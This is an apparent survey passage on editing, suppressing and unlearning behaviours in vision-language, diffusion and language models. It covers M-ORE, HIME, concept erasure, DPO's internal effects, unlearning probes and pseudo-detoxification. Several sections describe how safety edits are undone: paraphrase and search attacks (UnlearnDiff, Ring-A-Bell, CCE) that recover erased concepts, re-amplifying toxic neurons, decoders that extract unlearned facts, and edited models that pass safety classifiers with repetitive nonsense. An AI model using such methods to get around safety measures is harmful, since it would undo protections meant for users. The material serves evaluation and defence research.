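Li and colleagues propose M-ORE, a method for making a long series of corrections to a vision-language model. It addresses two problems with older editing methods.

In vision-language models, pictures produce larger activations than text. In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the average output of the connector was 51.5, compared with 10.0 to 25.5 for a sample of MLP layers. Editing methods such as AlphaEdit use activation statistics to decide which directions to protect. If these statistics combine pictures and text, the pictures dominate and the text gets little protection.

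The second problem is that successive edits tend to alter the same few weights, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. With MEND, reliability on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 96.8% after one caption correction to 0.1% after 100.

M-ORE edits the connector and the last seven layers of the language model. For each edited matrix, it works as follows:

1. It adds a product BA, as LoRA does, but freezes A, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Only B changes, starting from zero.
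2. For each correction, it calculates G, the gradient of −log p(correct answer) with respect to B.
3. It changes B by −ηGP, where η is the learning rate. The matrix P shrinks the update along directions that earlier edits have used heavily.
4. It averages the keys from the current edit and expresses the result in the coordinates set by A, which gives a vector z. It then updates P for the next edit:

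new P = P − (Pz)(Pz)ᵀ / (1 + zᵀPz)

Suppose P is diag(0.5, 0.5) and an edit gives z = (2, 0). Then Pz is (1, 0), the denominator is 3, and the new P is diag(0.17, 0.5). For the same gradient, the next edit will move B only a third as far along the first direction as along the second. P keeps the same dimensions after every edit, so the computation per edit doesn't grow.

Each edited part of the model has its own P, which keeps the large visual activations out of the calculations for the text layers. The paper's ablations don't test a single shared P, so they don't show how much this separation helps. When Li and colleagues let A change instead of freezing it, LLaVA-1.5's average score after 100 caption corrections fell from 90.7 to 72.6.

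They also corrected captions on Qwen3-VL, with the settings they had chosen for LLaVA-1.5:

| Edits | Reliability | Text generalisation | Image generalisation | Text locality | Image locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 84.62 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 96.92 |
| 10 | 95.51 | 96.35 | 88.84 | 95.93 | 97.55 | 94.84 |
| 100 | 91.85 | 92.54 | 80.50 | 91.63 | 93.33 | 89.97 |

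Image generalisation is the lowest score in every row. Editing the vision encoder as well might improve it. On LLaVA-1.5, doing so raised image generalisation for picture questions from 85.4 to 92.8 after 100 edits, but lowered reliability from 97.4 to 92.3. Editing only the encoder and connector gave worse scores on both measures.

These figures are good for 100 edits, and M-ORE beat all the other methods tested on LLaVA-1.5. But the paper's formulas score each edit immediately after it is made, and they measure locality against the model from one step earlier. The average could therefore be high even if the first correction no longer worked after the hundredth, or if many small shifts had added up to a large one. A developer can check for both problems by retesting all the edits at the end and comparing the final model with the original.

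Li and colleagues also examined cases where an edit changed the answer about a supposedly unrelated picture. These pictures were more similar to the edited one than other test pictures were (an average similarity of 0.32 against 0.06), and the original model's answers about them had lower confidence.

### Suppressing objects that aren't in the picture

Vision-language models sometimes describe things that a picture doesn't show. When describing a picture of a bedroom, a model may mention a chair that isn't there, because beds and chairs often appear together. *HIME* (Akl, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reduces these errors with a weight edit that extends the projection from the previous section.

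They start with pictures that each have two captions, an accurate one and a version in which GPT-3.5 has replaced objects with plausible inventions. The model processes both, and at each layer HIME subtracts the average activation for the false caption from that for the true one. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. With those directions as the columns of V, HIME multiplies the layer's MLP weights by

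N = I − s·VVᵀ

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. An earlier method, Nullu, in effect uses s = 1 in every layer it edits. In one of the paper's examples, Nullu removed an invented chair from the description but also the real bed. HIME sets s separately for each layer by comparing the model's attention on true and false captions. If the attention patterns are similar, the layer distinguishes poorly between them, and HIME edits it more strongly.

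The usual test is CHAIR, which has two scores. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines them as

- CHAIR-S = sentences with an invented object / all sentences
- CHAIR-I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

BLEU, in the last column, measures how closely the wording matches reference captions. Each cell gives the score before and after HIME.

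| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% → 16.8% | 12.2% → 7.4% | 14.6 → 14.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% → 15.4% | 8.6% → 5.2% | 15.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-8B | 20.8% → 17.2% | 5.4% → 4.4% | 11.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 6.0% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 9.8 → 8.9 |

The edit helped every model, but the newest one invented far fewer objects before the edit and lost some caption quality after it. The paper's main claim, an average reduction of 61.8% on CHAIR across three older models, doesn't fit these numbers. CHAIR-S fell by 48% for MiniGPT-4 and 33% for mPLUG-Owl2, so even a 100% reduction for the third model, LLaVA-1.5, would give an average of only 60%.

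A model can also lower CHAIR-S by mentioning fewer things. In a test of longer descriptions, GPT-4V judged the edited LLaVA-1.5's to be more accurate but slightly less detailed than the original model's. The fall in CHAIR-I is more reassuring because CHAIR-I is a share of the objects mentioned. The edited LLaVA-1.5's score for counting objects on a general test of perception is also reassuring, as it rose from 118 to 156. A developer should still count the real objects in the captions, as BOUND's tests counted real package names.

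### Adapters that spoiled a model's arithmetic

Training a model to replace one method with another can make it worse at the task. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same multiplication problems as text, pictures and, where possible, speech. In separate checks, the models identified the numbers with over 99% accuracy in every format, so most of their mistakes came from calculation rather than misreading.

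The team then tried to change how two sizes of Qwen3-VL multiply. For each size they trained three LoRA adapters, each on about 1,000 synthetic solutions using one method:

- column multiplication, digit by digit
- splitting a number into parts, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36
- rounding and correcting, as in 49 × 51 = 50² − 1

They tested every adapter on 144 new problems, which makes 432 comparisons per model.

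| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1 | 113 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4 | 117 |

The original models solved roughly half of such problems, so the adapters spoiled about half of the answers that had been right.

Balter and colleagues also trained a style-only adapter as a control. Its training examples had the format of a worked solution but no arithmetic specific to any of the three methods. Nearly all the changes it caused were also for the worse, although Balter and colleagues don't report how many there were. Forcing the model to use an unsuitable method therefore can't be the only cause of the damage.

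The paper suggests that the models already choose well between methods and that training on synthetic solutions disrupts this choice. That is possible, but the training setup offers simpler explanations. The team used default training settings, and many of the training problems had only two or three digits per number, while the test problems were on average about as hard as multiplying two six- or seven-digit numbers. A lower learning rate, harder examples and some of the model's own correct solutions in the training data might have prevented much of the harm. A style-only control would also be useful in suppression experiments, because it can show whether the format of the replacement answers causes harm.

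### Models that draw from a prompt

A text-conditioned diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which a network called the denoiser uses at every step to predict what noise to remove. Most such models work on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder converts the result into pixels.

In older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention, where each part of the unfinished picture draws information from the prompt's tokens. Two matrices in each cross-attention layer turn the token vectors into keys and values. Newer models often process text and picture together. *SIA* (Alimohammadi, Izadpanah and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUX.2-Klein, in which a single transformer receives both text and image tokens.

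A developer can edit the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices or the rest of the denoiser. Editing the first two mainly changes how the model responds to words, which may not be enough if the user can also supply a picture. Alimohammadi and colleagues found this problem in an image editor that copies changes from a pair of before-and-after pictures. Suppose the second picture adds a logo and a new background, and the user wants only the background. Deleting the logo from the prompt doesn't reliably work, because the model can still copy it from the picture. Similarly, a generator that no longer responds to the word "Snoopy" may still draw him if a user uploads his picture.

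Some newer models write text and draw pictures with a shared language model. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited facts in the language part of three such models and checked whether the pictures changed too. After an edit saying that apples are blue, for instance, a request for a picture of an apple should produce a blue one. These are results for PMET, a method similar to MEMIT:

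| Model | Correct in text | Correct in pictures | Correct in pictures after stating the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

For the last column, the model first wrote out its knowledge of the subject, then generated the image with that text as an extra instruction. This helped Ovis-U1 a lot but BLIP3o-4B hardly at all.

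The gap probably arises because an edit can change a text answer by making one token slightly more probable than another. The image generator instead receives the language model's activations, which the edit may shift only slightly or in a direction that has little effect on the picture. In Ovis-U1, a frozen layer between the language model and the image generator seems to filter out much of the change. A developer who suppresses a subject in such a model's text therefore has to test its pictures separately.

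### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure means suppressing a subject, style or person in an image generator. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) divides the methods into three groups: those that train the model away from a concept, such as ESD (erased Stable Diffusion); those that weaken the model's attention to it, such as Forget-Me-Not and MACE; and those that calculate new attention weights directly, such as UCE (unified concept editing).

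ESD reverses a technique that image generators normally use to follow a prompt more closely. Write ε(x, c) for the noise that the original model predicts in an unfinished picture x with prompt c, and ε(x) for its prediction with an empty prompt. The difference between them shows what the prompt contributes, and normal generation exaggerates that difference. ESD trains a copy of the model, ε′, to do the opposite:

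loss = |ε′(x, c) − [ε(x) − η(ε(x, c) − ε(x))]|²

Here c is the concept to erase and η sets the strength. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the target for η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The trained model then steers its output away from the concept when the prompt includes it. The original model supplies the targets, so the developer doesn't need to collect pictures.

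The choice of which weights to train affects how far the change spreads. Training only the cross-attention layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits suppressing an artist's style. Training the other layers works better for content such as nudity, which can appear without the prompt mentioning it, but risks damaging more of the model's other output.

UCE needs no gradient descent. For each key or value matrix W in cross-attention, it finds a new matrix W′ that minimises

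sum over erased concepts of |W′c − Wc*|² + sum over protected concepts of |W′c − Wc|²

where c is the text vector for a concept and c* is the vector for its replacement. To erase Snoopy, c* could be the vector for "dog". The solution is

W′ = (Σ Wc*cᵀ + Σ Wccᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ)⁻¹

In the first bracket, the first sum covers the erased concepts and the second covers the protected ones. The last sum covers both. MEMIT uses much the same least-squares calculation.

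A small example shows how UCE can harm related concepts. Suppose the first entry of a vector represents "cartoon character", the second represents "dog", and W returns every vector unchanged. UCE replaces "Snoopy" with "dog", first protecting only "dog" and then also protecting "Pikachu".

| Concept | Original output | Dog protected | Dog and Pikachu protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (erased) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.33, 1) |
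| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.33, 1) |
| Pikachu | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0) |

With only "dog" protected, the edit works perfectly on Snoopy but also erases Pikachu. Protecting both "dog" and Pikachu leaves a third of Snoopy's cartoon component in place and still changes the two protected concepts. Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, which gives more room to separate concepts, but similar concepts still overlap.

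Editing a model by direct calculation can be very fast. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one GPU, with little damage to other subjects. According to *TEA* (2026), methods that train the model often take a lot of computation and may degrade unrelated images, while faster methods remain vulnerable to prompts designed to get around them.

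### Scoring an erasure

Three automatic scores are common:

| Score | What it measures | Erased concept | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | How well a picture matches a text, according to the model CLIP | Low | High |
| FID | How far one set of pictures differs statistically from another | Not usually reported | Low |
| LPIPS | How different two pictures look | High | Low |

An image of random noise would get a low CLIP score and a high LPIPS, so neither result shows that the erasure went well. Someone should also look at what the model generates in place of the erased concept.

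The test prompts also need checking, because a method could otherwise get credit for removing something that wouldn't have appeared anyway. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps only prompts for which the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the concept in all five attempts, and uses 200 per concept. To measure side effects, it tests the model on five other painters, including Monet and Picasso, five everyday objects and 200 general captions.

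Damage is most likely among concepts that resemble the erased one. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) erases Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob, then tests the model on legislators and on two similar concepts, Pikachu and dogs. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) erases both Snoopy and the style of Van Gogh, then checks that the model can still draw an ordinary dog. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks concentrate on how thoroughly a concept is erased and do little to test whether similar concepts survive as they should.

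According to the same paper, a prompt with a related meaning but different words can bring back an erased concept. For example, a model that no longer draws Snoopy by name might still draw him when asked for "the white beagle from Peanuts". Adding reference pictures to the erasure can cover more of the concept, but may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses a broader set of tests. Besides direct requests, it tries paraphrases from the EraseBench benchmark and neighbouring concepts from the SEE benchmark. It also runs three attacks that search for inputs that recover the concept. UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell search for prompts, while CCE adjusts the text vectors directly and so can find inputs that no ordinary wording would produce. CCE requires access to the model's internals, so it matters most to a developer who plans to publish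 the weights. For a generator that people can use only through a website, paraphrases and uploaded pictures are more important tests.

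## What the change does to internal representations

A model that has stopped insulting people may have lost the weights that produced the insults, or it may still have those weights but no longer use them. The replies look the same either way, so a developer has to examine the weights and activations to tell which happened. The difference matters because weights still in place may produce insults again after later changes to the model.

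Take a single neuron (one key-value pair of an MLP layer) whose value pushes the output towards insults. Suppose its coefficient is 2 and its value has a component of 3 along a toxic direction, so it adds 6 to the residual stream along that direction. Suppression could cancel this in three ways:

| | Coefficient | Value's toxic component | Added by other neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
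| Removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned down | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Routed around | 2 | 3 | −6 | 0 |

Unlike turning a neuron down or routing around it, removal changes what the neuron stores. Researchers often use "bypass" for both of the first two, which are hard to tell apart in practice because neurons in earlier layers can turn a later neuron down by changing the input that its key responds to.

### Probes, projections and patches

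A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a behaviour from a model's activations. If a probe still succeeds after suppression, the information is still there, but the model may not be using it. Genadi's probes detected sycophancy almost perfectly in Gemma's residual stream, yet steering the residual stream along the probes' directions had no useful effect.

Projection measures how much each neuron writes along the probe's direction d. For one neuron, with coefficient m and value v,

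fall in toxicity = (m_before × v_before − m_after × v_after) · d

This takes little compute, even for every neuron in a model, but it covers only a neuron's direct contribution, not its influence on later layers. A related tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer's activations to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a behaviour. Causal tracing, the form Meng's team used to locate facts, copies activations between two runs of the same model. To study suppression, researchers can run the original and changed models on the same prompts and copy some of the changed model's activations into the original. If the original then stops producing insults, for example, those activations are enough to produce the change. Because components interact, the effects of patching them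 separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together.

### Does DPO switch off a few toxic neurons?

The dispute over what DPO does inside a model began with Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a toxicity probe with 94% accuracy on GPT-2 Medium and looked for the MLP value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Several of these promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and ordinary continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

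Lee and colleagues found that DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Every set of weights they compared, including the toxic values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the coefficients of the toxic values had dropped. They attribute this drop to small changes in many values in earlier layers, which together add an offset to the residual stream so that it matches the toxic keys less well.

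Most of the neurons that supply the offset are inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a small negative coefficient instead of zero, so shifting its value vector in one direction pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a coefficient of −0.1, and each value vector shifts by −0.001 along some direction. Each neuron adds 0.0001 along that direction, and together they add 1.

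To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of them by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This is strong evidence that DPO hadn't removed the toxic values. It is weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing their activation, because making toxic neurons ten times more sensitive might restore toxic output however DPO had suppressed it.

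Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that second claim on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. (Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, is also an author of this one.) They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of pairs.
2. They averaged every neuron's activation over the 1,199 prompts, with 20 generated tokens per prompt, before and after DPO.
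3. In the original model, they set a chosen group of neurons to the averages from after DPO and left everything else alone.
4. They measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

They defined toxic neurons in two ways. One set contained the 256 neurons whose values pointed most nearly along the toxicity probe. The other contained only neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included a toxic one, of which Llama-3.1-8B had seven. These are the results for Llama:

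| Version | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.496 | 0% |
| 7 neurons with toxic tokens patched | 0.491 | 2% |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.488 | 3% |
| Four larger groups patched | 0.278 | 85% |
| DPO | 0.241 | 100% |

Across the four models, the 256 neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and the smaller sets for 0.4% to 20%. Both maximums come from GPT-2 Medium, the model used in the original study.

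The two papers disagree less than Yang and colleagues suggest when they describe the earlier theory as being about a few dampened neurons. Both found that the values before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and both describe small changes spread over the whole network. The patching results are evidence against the last step of the earlier theory, that the offset works mainly by keeping toxic neurons switched off.

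### The four groups of neurons

DPO changed the activations of almost all MLP neurons a little. Between 52% and 58% of them then wrote less along the toxic direction, and the rest wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less by two signs: whether the value points towards or away from toxicity, and whether the coefficient was positive or negative before DPO. Here is an invented example of each, in which a value's component along the toxic direction is 0.5 or −0.5:

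| Value points | Coefficient | Contribution to toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 2.00 → 1.96 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 |
| Away from toxicity | 2.00 → 2.04 | −1.00 → −1.02 |
| Away from toxicity | −0.14 → −0.10 | 0.07 → 0.05 |

Each contribution falls by 0.02, but only the first neuron is toxic in the sense that it promotes insults. Some of the values that point away from toxicity are nearly opposite to swear words, so they promote swear words when their signs are reversed.

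In Llama, the four groups are about equal in size and contain 239,460 neurons in total. Patching them one after another lowered toxicity to 0.488, 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. The first group has about 61,000 neurons whose values point towards toxicity and whose coefficients were positive, but patching it lowered toxicity no more than patching the 256 neurons did. The last group seems to matter most, though this may be partly because the other three had already been patched.

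Many tiny shifts across neurons reproduce most of DPO's effect, while a few large shifts do not. The four groups are not themselves a finding, because sorting neurons by two signs always gives four combinations. On GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the patch left out the neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way.

Yang and colleagues also produced similar shifts without using a DPO-trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1%, each in the direction that, according to the theory, should reduce toxicity. The toxicity score was 0.241, the same as with DPO. However, this method worsened the text more, reducing its overlap with real Wikipedia continuations from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

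The grouping depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the team tried three directions on GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the groups no longer made sense. The patches also use average activations, so they can't reproduce changes that vary from prompt to prompt.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on both theories. Under DPO, NPO and the paper's own method, REPO, the neurons that changed most were those pointing most strongly towards or away from toxicity. This supports the idea that neurons opposed to toxicity play a part.

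They also tested whether a simple offset explains the suppression. At each layer, they took the average difference between the original and suppressed models' activations and projected that direction out while the suppressed model ran. On GPT-2 Medium, this raised toxicity after DPO from 0.224 to 0.315, undoing about a third of the drop from the original model's 0.513. On Gemma-2B, toxicity rose only from 0.244 to 0.248. One fixed direction per layer therefore accounts for some of DPO's effect on GPT-2 Medium and almost none of its effect on Gemma-2B.

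### Does DINM erase anything?

Wang and colleagues used the bypass theory to argue for DINM, which edits one MLP matrix using a single example. They used a toxicity probe to score that matrix in Mistral-7B after SFT, DPO and DINM. SFT and DPO barely changed the matrix's toxicity but changed the activations entering it. DINM left those activations unchanged and reduced the matrix's toxicity by 2.72%. Wang and colleagues concluded that SFT and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM partly erases it.

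The unchanged activations are not evidence for this, because they follow from the method itself. DINM trains only the one matrix, and its input depends on earlier weights, which stay frozen. Any edit to that matrix alone, good or bad, would leave its input unchanged.

A reduction of 2.72% is also very small compared with the rise in safe answers, and about half of that rise came from DINM's added instruction. Perhaps the edit mainly made the matrix promote refusals and left most of its toxic content in place. Wang and colleagues call their explanation hypothetical, and one could test it by restoring only the part of the matrix that the probe scores as toxic. If the model still refused, the small loss of toxicity would not explain its safe answers.

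ROME and MEMIT may also bypass the old answer rather than remove it, even though they permanently change the weights that store it. Results from Hase's team suggest that the new answer outweighs copies of the old one in other layers.

### Facts that survive unlearning

Facts are a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what the model should have lost. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, first proved that a model's final activations can contain an answer that never affects its output. Suppose the final activations are the vector (3, s), and the stored vectors for the tokens "2004" and "2005" are (1, 2) and (0, 2). The scores are then 3 + 2s and 2s. The first is always 3 higher, so if these are the only two tokens, the model gives "2004" a probability of 95% whatever s is, even if s perfectly records the right year.

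To look for such hidden answers, they trained a new decoder for each layer that wrote out answers from that layer's activations. One question was when, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for John and David Furnish. The model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but the decoders at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005, for both. Linear probes had earlier failed to recover hazardous biology knowledge from models unlearned with RMU, but these decoders recovered a good deal of it. When a probe fails to find knowledge, it may therefore only be because the probe is too simple.

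The team trained the decoders on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers and tested them on the other 20%. TOFU has 20 questions about each made-up author, so if the split was random, a decoder could have learned a lot during training about the authors in its test questions. Running the same procedure on a model that had never seen the material would show how much of the result comes from the decoder alone.

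The same team's unlearning method, PARS, trains a model to defeat such decoders. After PARS, 13.0% of the model's answers on TOFU implied the true one, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 26.7% before unlearning. The paper calls this perfect forgetting, but it clearly isn't, since the leakage score with 64 sampled answers per question was still 73.7, against 84.3 for the original model.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training a decoder. They use the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model trained without the target material. At each layer, they copy the reference model's activations into the original and measure the fall in the log probability of the correct answer. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's activations:

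share erased = fall with the unlearned model's activations / fall with the reference model's activations

They limit this ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the reference model causes a larger fall. In one example, the falls at layer 13 were 0.299 for the unlearned model and 1.299 for the reference model, so unlearning had erased 23% of the knowledge there by this measure, compared with 100% by the logit lens. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations into a form that the original model's later layers could still decode but the final scoring step couldn't. Over all layers, the score was 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with patching.

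Lee, Kim and Jo applied this to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. These are scores for the version of each method that did best on the usual tests:

| Method | Share erased |
|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| DPO with "I don't know" as the good reply | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.52 |
| SFT on "I don't know" | 0.25 |

None of these methods reached 0.77, the score that best separated models that had trained on the material from models that hadn't. AltPO, which trains the model on plausible alternative answers, passed that threshold with 0.82. UNDIAL also passed it, with 0.87, but an attacker could easily tell that the UNDIAL model had seen the material.

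Erasure can also vary by type of question. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the score was 0.62 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for names and book titles. These results are for short facts about made-up authors and might differ for longer answers or for behaviours.

### LoRA adapters and 17 attention heads

Much less is known about how LoRA suppresses a behaviour internally, because studies of its effects on activations mostly use adapters trained on general instructions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reports that LoRA shifts the model's next-token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) proposes measuring a component's role by disabling it and recording the change in the probability of the adapted model's top token. The method would also work for a suppression adapter, though it does not show whether the probability rises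 or falls.

A small adapter can have a large effect on the activations. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) compared Gemma-2-9B's residual stream with and without adapters of different ranks. At layer 38, the average length of the difference was 321 for the rank-4 adapter and 331 for the rank-32 adapter, which had eight times as many weights. The experiment used a single random seed. Prasanth K also argues that adapters create features unlike the model's existing ones, but the reported similarities are about what random directions would give, so they could reflect noise.

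One exploratory experiment used patching to repair a Qwen2.5-7B model that had been fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran this model and the clean original on the same prompts, then searched 1,008 components for a set whose activations, copied from the clean model into the fine-tuned one, would make the answers safe. The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged answers to 36 new questions without being told which version had written each one.

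| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Badly fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The components that the adapter altered most weren't the ones whose activations mattered most (rank correlation −0.17), so inspecting the weight changes alone would have identified the wrong ones. Removing one direction helped much less than copying 17 heads, which suggests that the bad advice depended on several components.

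The experimenter also added the bad-advice direction to the clean model. The model's average margin in favour of safe answers on multiple-choice questions fell from 25.1 to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before and 12 with a random direction of the same length. Multiple-choice scores can therefore make a direction's effect on written answers look much larger than it is.

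These numbers are small and come from one seed. On a Llama model, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, while the clean model gave 24. The method needs both models in memory. It probably also relies on LoRA leaving the original weights frozen, which keeps the two models' activations comparable. The experimenter didn't try it on a fully fine-tuned model. Since the copied activations come from the clean model, the repair shows which heads can carry safe advice, but not whether the bad model's own activations still contained it.

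### What would count as removal

If a probe or patch recovers the old behaviour, some of what produced it has survived the change, though this doesn't always mean that the method failed. Failure to recover it is inconclusive, because the behaviour may be gone or a better probe may still find it.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and could restore the supposedly forgotten information after most of them. They could also restore it after retraining from a pretrained checkpoint without the forgotten images, because the checkpoint already contained general visual features. For example, a classifier that has never trained on pictures of cats may still represent fur and whiskers, which make cats easy to recognise. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also recovered forgotten classes, using linear probes, and found that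 unlearning had mainly changed the final classifier weights.

Toxicity is a similar case. A model has to represent rudeness to moderate comments or explain why a message upset someone, so a probe should be able to detect toxicity in a useful model's activations. REPO nevertheless trains the model until a small network can't distinguish token activations in toxic continuations from those in ordinary ones. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's. Gemma-2B's general-knowledge score was 41.8% before training and 42.2% after, but that test doesn't measure whether the model can still recognise abuse. A developer who aims for this kind of erasure should test that separately.

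The best available standard for judging whether a behaviour is gone is a reference model that never learned it, and Lee, Kim and Jo calibrate their score against one. Researchers can train such a model when the target is knowledge about made-up authors. For flattery, they would need a capable model trained on text without any flattery, and nobody has one. A developer can therefore find evidence that flattery has only been bypassed, but has no comparable way to show that it's gone.

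## Testing whether the behaviour is suppressed

It may be impossible to prove that a behaviour has gone from a model's weights, but most developers would settle for a model that no longer shows it. Even that is easy to misjudge, because some edited models pass a safety test by writing nonsense, and some tests give the model part of the correct answer.

### Safe answers that are only repetition

A safety classifier looks for harmful content, so it would pass a nonsensical reply even though the model hasn't refused the request. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term pseudo-detoxification for cases where an edited model's answers pass as safe because its output has broken down. In one example, the reply to an attack prompt about how to hack a cash machine is "Car. Car. Car. Car."

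DINM, which edits one layer using a single attack prompt, was tested on six models with seven or eight billion parameters. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten training steps, unsafe answers to 50 SafeEdit items largely disappeared. But most of the models' output was also very repetitive, and the output of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B was almost entirely repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

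The team then varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the number of steps from 1 to 15. Stronger edits generally reduced unsafe answers and increased repetition. On Mistral-7B, high learning rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. With low rates, extra steps eventually stopped helping. The team also tested FT-M, which fine-tunes a chosen part of the model, and found a similar trade-off, even on Qwen2-7B.

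An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer who tries two strengths of an edit on 50 attack prompts.

| Version | Unsafe | Repetitive | Passed by the classifier | Safe and readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28 | 0 | 22 (44%) | 22 (44%) |
| Gentle edit | 10 | 3 | 40 (80%) | 37 (74%) |
| Strong edit | 2 | 30 | 48 (96%) | 18 (36%) |

The strong edit produces the most answers that pass the classifier, 48 of 50, but 30 of those are repetition, so it gives fewer usable safe answers than the unedited model. Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Counted this way, there are 28 failures without editing, 13 with the gentle edit and 32 with the strong edit, which makes the gentle edit the clear choice.

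Choosing settings by this count led to very different settings for different models, and those copied from one model could easily ruin another. For DINM, the chosen learning rate was 0.00005 with two steps for Mistral-7B, but 0.0005 with 13 steps for Qwen2-7B.

Their repetition detector flags a reply if one token dominates it, if repeated phrases cover much of it, or if it ends in a loop. It is designed to catch only extreme cases, so it would miss fluent but irrelevant text. A second language model can catch such text by judging whether each reply responds to the request. Perplexity is a poor substitute for these checks because repeated words are easy to predict, so a repetitive reply can score well.

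### Several edits, several languages

Developers usually want to suppress more than one harmful answer. Dong and colleagues applied ten DINM edits to each model in sequence and retested all ten attack prompts after every edit. Failures fell steadily, as intended, only for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became very repetitive. Ministral-8B stayed readable but gave more unsafe answers, apparently because the edits interfered with one another. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. The team tried only one order of the ten prompts, so the exact number of edits at which a model got worse means little, but DINM isn't ready for a long list of harmful requests if ten edits can make it fail.

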